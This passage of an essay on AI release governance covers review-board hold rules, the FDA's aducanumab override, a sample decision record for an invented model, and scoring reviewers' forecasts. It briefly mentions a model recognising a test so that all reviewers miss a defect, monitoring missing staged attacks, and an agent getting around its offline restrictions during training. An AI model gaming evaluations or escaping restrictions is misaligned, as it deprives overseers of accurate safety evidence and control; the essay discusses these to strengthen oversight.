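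The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one model in ten has a serious defect, a two-member hold would catch about 54 more defective models per 1,000 reviews than a majority vote and stop about 40 more sound ones. That is worthwhile even if the two mistakes are equally bad. A one-member hold would catch another 25 defective models but stop another 232 sound ones, so it is better than a two-member hold only if releasing a defective model is more than about nine times as bad as stopping a sound one.

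If any member could stop a release, people would soon learn to discount such holds, even though the rule seems justified when the possible harm is thousands of deaths, easily more than nine times the harm of a delay. With one defective model in ten, only about 25% of one-member holds would concern a real defect, compared with 63% of two-member holds. If one model in a hundred were defective, the figures would fall to 3% and 13%.

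Correlation between reviewers can change which rule is better. In the "shared blind spot" column, half of the defects are invisible to all seven reviewers, perhaps because they all relied on a test that the model had recognised. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting each of the other defects, so each still catches 30% overall. A one-member hold now catches almost no more defects than a two-member hold, but it stops just as many sound models as before. It is justified only if a defective release is at least about 270 times as harmful as a false stop.

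The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a hold requires. An executive can write a one-page answer in an hour, while delaying a launch by a month may cost a great deal. A company could therefore let any one member demand a written answer before the decision, and let any two members stop the launch until a board committee has read that answer and ruled. The committee would have to rule within five working days. With the numbers above, mistaken objections would lead to an unnecessary answer for 30.2% of sound models and an unnecessary stop for 4.4%.

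### The override on aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although its advisory committee had rejected the main evidence that the drug worked. The manufacturer, Biogen, had ended both of its large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* describes how, with three more months of data, the high dose met the main goal of one trial, EMERGE. The other trial, ENGAGE, still failed.

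FDA staff disagreed about what this meant. RAPS reported that the agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, found no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease and called for another study. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, the clinical review was much more favorable, and the contrast dismayed the committee.

When the committee met on November 6, 2020, the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) let its 11 members answer yes, no or uncertain. Alzheimer's News Today's *FDA Committee Votes Do Not Support Aducanumab as Effective Treatment* reports that one member voted yes, eight no and two uncertain on whether EMERGE, considered without regard to ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. The members were more favourable about the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, with five voting yes and six uncertain, according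 to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. On the last question, whether they could reasonably treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness given all the results, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, for a different reason. Billy Dunn, who ran its neuroscience office, wrote to the committee's chairman that day. Dunn (2021) explained in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* that aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in patients' brains. The agency considered this reduction reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, which was enough for accelerated approval, the procedure it had used for eteplirsen. It also gave weight to the lack of good treatments. Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, told the public in *FDA’s Decision to Approve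 New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* that Biogen would have to run another trial and that the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial did not confirm a benefit.

The committee thus received a prompt, reasoned answer in writing, but its members had never been asked to consider the question on which the approval rested, whether a fall in plaque could stand in for a benefit to patients. Dunn acknowledged that they had not directly discussed accelerated approval. *Biogen’s Alzheimer’s Drug Gets FDA Approval, Mixed Reviews* (Grens, 2021) reported that three members resigned, including Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman. Some of those who left complained that the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

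A chief executive could do something similar by accepting the reviewers' finding that a model's safeguards are too weak, but releasing it anyway because a competitor already sells a comparable model. The reviewers may know a lot about how comparable the two models are. If the decider wants to rely on an argument the reviewers haven't examined, the rules should require the decider to send it to them before the release.

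A month after approving the drug, the FDA narrowed its approved use to patients in the early stages of the disease. European and Japanese regulators declined to approve it that December. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in randomised trials. According to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or efficacy. It also ended the confirmatory trial, for which the FDA had allowed up to nine years.

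None of this proves that the override was wrong. Medicare's restriction would have hurt sales even if the drug worked. *Aducanumab produced a clinically meaningful benefit in association with amyloid lowering* defends both the drug and the FDA's close contact with Biogen. Two later drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, which makes the agency's reasoning about plaque look better than it did in 2021. The case against how the FDA reached its decision is stronger. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022), based on an 18-month investigation by congressional staff, criticised an "atypical collaboration" between regulator and company (quoted in Fortune, 2022) and found that the agency had not followed its own rules for documenting contacts (Aboulenein, 2022, *Congressional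 report*). The FDA and Biogen defended the process.

The inspector general of the US health department later looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals and found that the FDA had granted three of them despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For one drug, records of some meetings with the company seemed to be missing. BioPharma Dive reported that the inspector general suggested requiring a senior council to meet whenever reviewers fail to agree, an advisory committee raises significant concerns, or a company relies on analyses it had not planned. According to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), the FDA agreed to keep better records but rejected the proposal to send more cases to the council.

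An automatic trigger of this kind would suit AI releases well because no member would have to risk asking for a review. For example, a company could send a case to its board committee whenever the highest and lowest final estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points, or whenever the chief executive goes against the majority.

### What the decision record contains

The record should let someone who missed the meeting work out what the decider knew and why they went ahead. It should fit on about a page so that busy people read it. Members in the minority write their own statement, which the chair may not edit, and the decider reads it before deciding. The decider then answers each point, and the objectors state whether they accept the answer.

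Here is a completed record for Kestrel, the invented model from earlier sections. All the figures are invented too.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question put | Should the company sell Kestrel to all business customers, with refusals, identity checks and monitoring as safeguards? |
| Forecast question | How likely is it that, within 90 days of launch, staff will confirm a serious attack attempt that monitoring missed? |
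| Evidence | Safety case, version 3. In an independent test of the launch version, monitoring missed 12 of 300 staged attacks |
| First estimates, members A to G | 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 60% |
| Final estimates | 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35 and 50% |
| Recommendation | A to E favour release; F and G oppose it |
| Minority statement | "Monitoring missed 4% of the attacks, and the safety case allows 1%. Ten of the 12 missed attacks used several accounts. Kestrel should wait until monitoring can link accounts and has passed a new test." |
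| Decision, March 12 | The chief executive approves sale to 500 customers whose identity staff have checked |
| Decider's answer | "I accept the 4% figure and that it exceeds our limit. I don't accept that we must wait. If each customer has one account, nobody can spread an attack over several. The other two missed attacks show a risk that I accept for 500 known customers." |
| Objectors' reply | F accepts the answer. G does not, because a criminal could steal several customers' passwords. One objector cannot stop the launch |
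| Estimates for the approved plan | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15 and 20% |
| Conditions | One account per customer (head of product). A new test with 300 attacks by April 20 (head of monitoring). No more customers until monitoring has flagged all 300 |
| Reopen the decision if | Staff confirm a serious attempt that monitoring missed; one person gains control of two accounts; an update makes Kestrel refuse fewer attack requests |
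| Next review | June 10 |

The chief executive's answer contains a claim that events can disprove. If a criminal uses three stolen accounts in April, everyone can see that G was right, and staff know they must reopen the decision. An entry such as "members discussed monitoring and were satisfied" would leave nothing to check. The conditions are also useful because each has an owner and a test or limit that staff can verify.

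Company lawyers may worry that a plaintiff will quote G's reply in court. That could happen, and fear of it may lead members to write blandly or settle their differences in private. But missing records cause trouble too, as the FDA learned from two investigations. A written answer may also be an executive's best evidence that they took a warning seriously.

### Scoring forecasts after release

The body can use the estimates in its decision records to learn, over time, whose judgement to trust. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast of a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers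 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two members forecast, for five releases, whether outside testers would break the model's refusals within 30 days.

| Release | Member F | Member A | Did testers break the refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | No |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | No |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | No |

F's score is

(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 5 = 0.102

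while A's is about 0.33. Someone who knew only that testers succeed 40% of the time, and gave that answer for every release, would have scored 0.24. A therefore did worse than a person who had not read the evidence. With only five releases this could be bad luck, and a body needs dozens of forecasts before it relies on such a comparison.

The score is almost useless for judging forecasts of disasters. If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, there is a 67% chance that 20 releases will pass without one. If they do, a member who always forecast 0.1% will score better than one who always forecast the correct 2%. Members should therefore also forecast more common events related to the same danger, such as whether testers bypass the model's refusals or whether staff take more than an hour to act on an alert.

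A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. G put the risk of selling Kestrel to all business customers at 50%, and the company restricted the sale. If nothing goes wrong by June, G may still have been right, so the record has separate estimates for the plan the company adopted. It is even harder to learn from models that a company holds back. OpenAI will never find out from public use whether GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in 2026, would have caused harm, so forecast scores cannot measure how often reviewers stop a safe release.

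### Telling a working procedure from a ritual

Good forecasts are of little use if nobody acts on them. The simplest check is to log each objection and what changed because of it. Suppose staff and members raise 40 objections in a year. Nine lead to a new or repeated test, 12 to a stronger safeguard, three to a later launch date and 16 to no change. If none of the 40 had led to a change, the review would probably be a formality, even if the body kept careful minutes.

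Outside checks can easily miss whether objections affect decisions. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review concentrates on procedure and leaves out the substance of the outcomes, so a company could pass it even if no objection had ever changed a decision. Anthropic has made a more useful promise about some models it deploys internally between Risk Reports. In the next report, it will discuss how it made the deployment decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. Companies could do the same for every public release.

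The companies that signed the White House accord will also have to decide what to check. They agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The committee could ask for the log of objections at its first meeting.

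Counts of objections and the changes they lead to become less reliable once people know they will be judged on them. A product team can leave an obvious test out of its plan and add it when somebody objects, or set the launch a week late so it can give the week back. Reviewers can split one concern into six objections. A company can limit this by keeping the counts out of bonuses and promotions, and by asking an outsider to read a random sample of objections each year and judge whether the changes mattered.

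A low count of objections can mean that the models are safe or that people are keeping quiet. If each of seven independent reviewers objects by mistake to 5% of sound models, as in the earlier example, the chance that ten sound models in a row draw no objection is 0.698¹⁰, or about 3%. A chair should therefore worry if ten launches pass without an objection, even if every launch went well. The members have more likely stopped looking for problems or stopped reporting them than become unusually accurate.

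The analyst can use an anonymous survey to ask whether anyone had a doubt they did not raise. The survey will not detect inattention, because people who missed a problem have nothing to report. To test for inattention, the analyst can run a practice review with a deliberate error in the evidence file, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model. If nobody mentions the error, the lack of objections to real releases is poor evidence that those releases were safe.

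Near misses, in which a safeguard fails without causing serious harm, provide evidence long before a disaster does. One example is the OpenAI training incident of September 20, 2026, when an agent got around its offline restrictions. The reviewer of such a case should have had no part in the original decision, and should find out whether anyone predicted the failure, what answer they received, and whether the event met a condition for reopening the decision.

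To allow for hindsight, the reviewer should also examine an equal number of uneventful releases in the same way. If members objected before eight of ten near misses but only three of ten uneventful releases, their objections are a useful signal, and the decider should give them more weight. If they objected equally often in both groups, the body needs better evidence or different reviewers.
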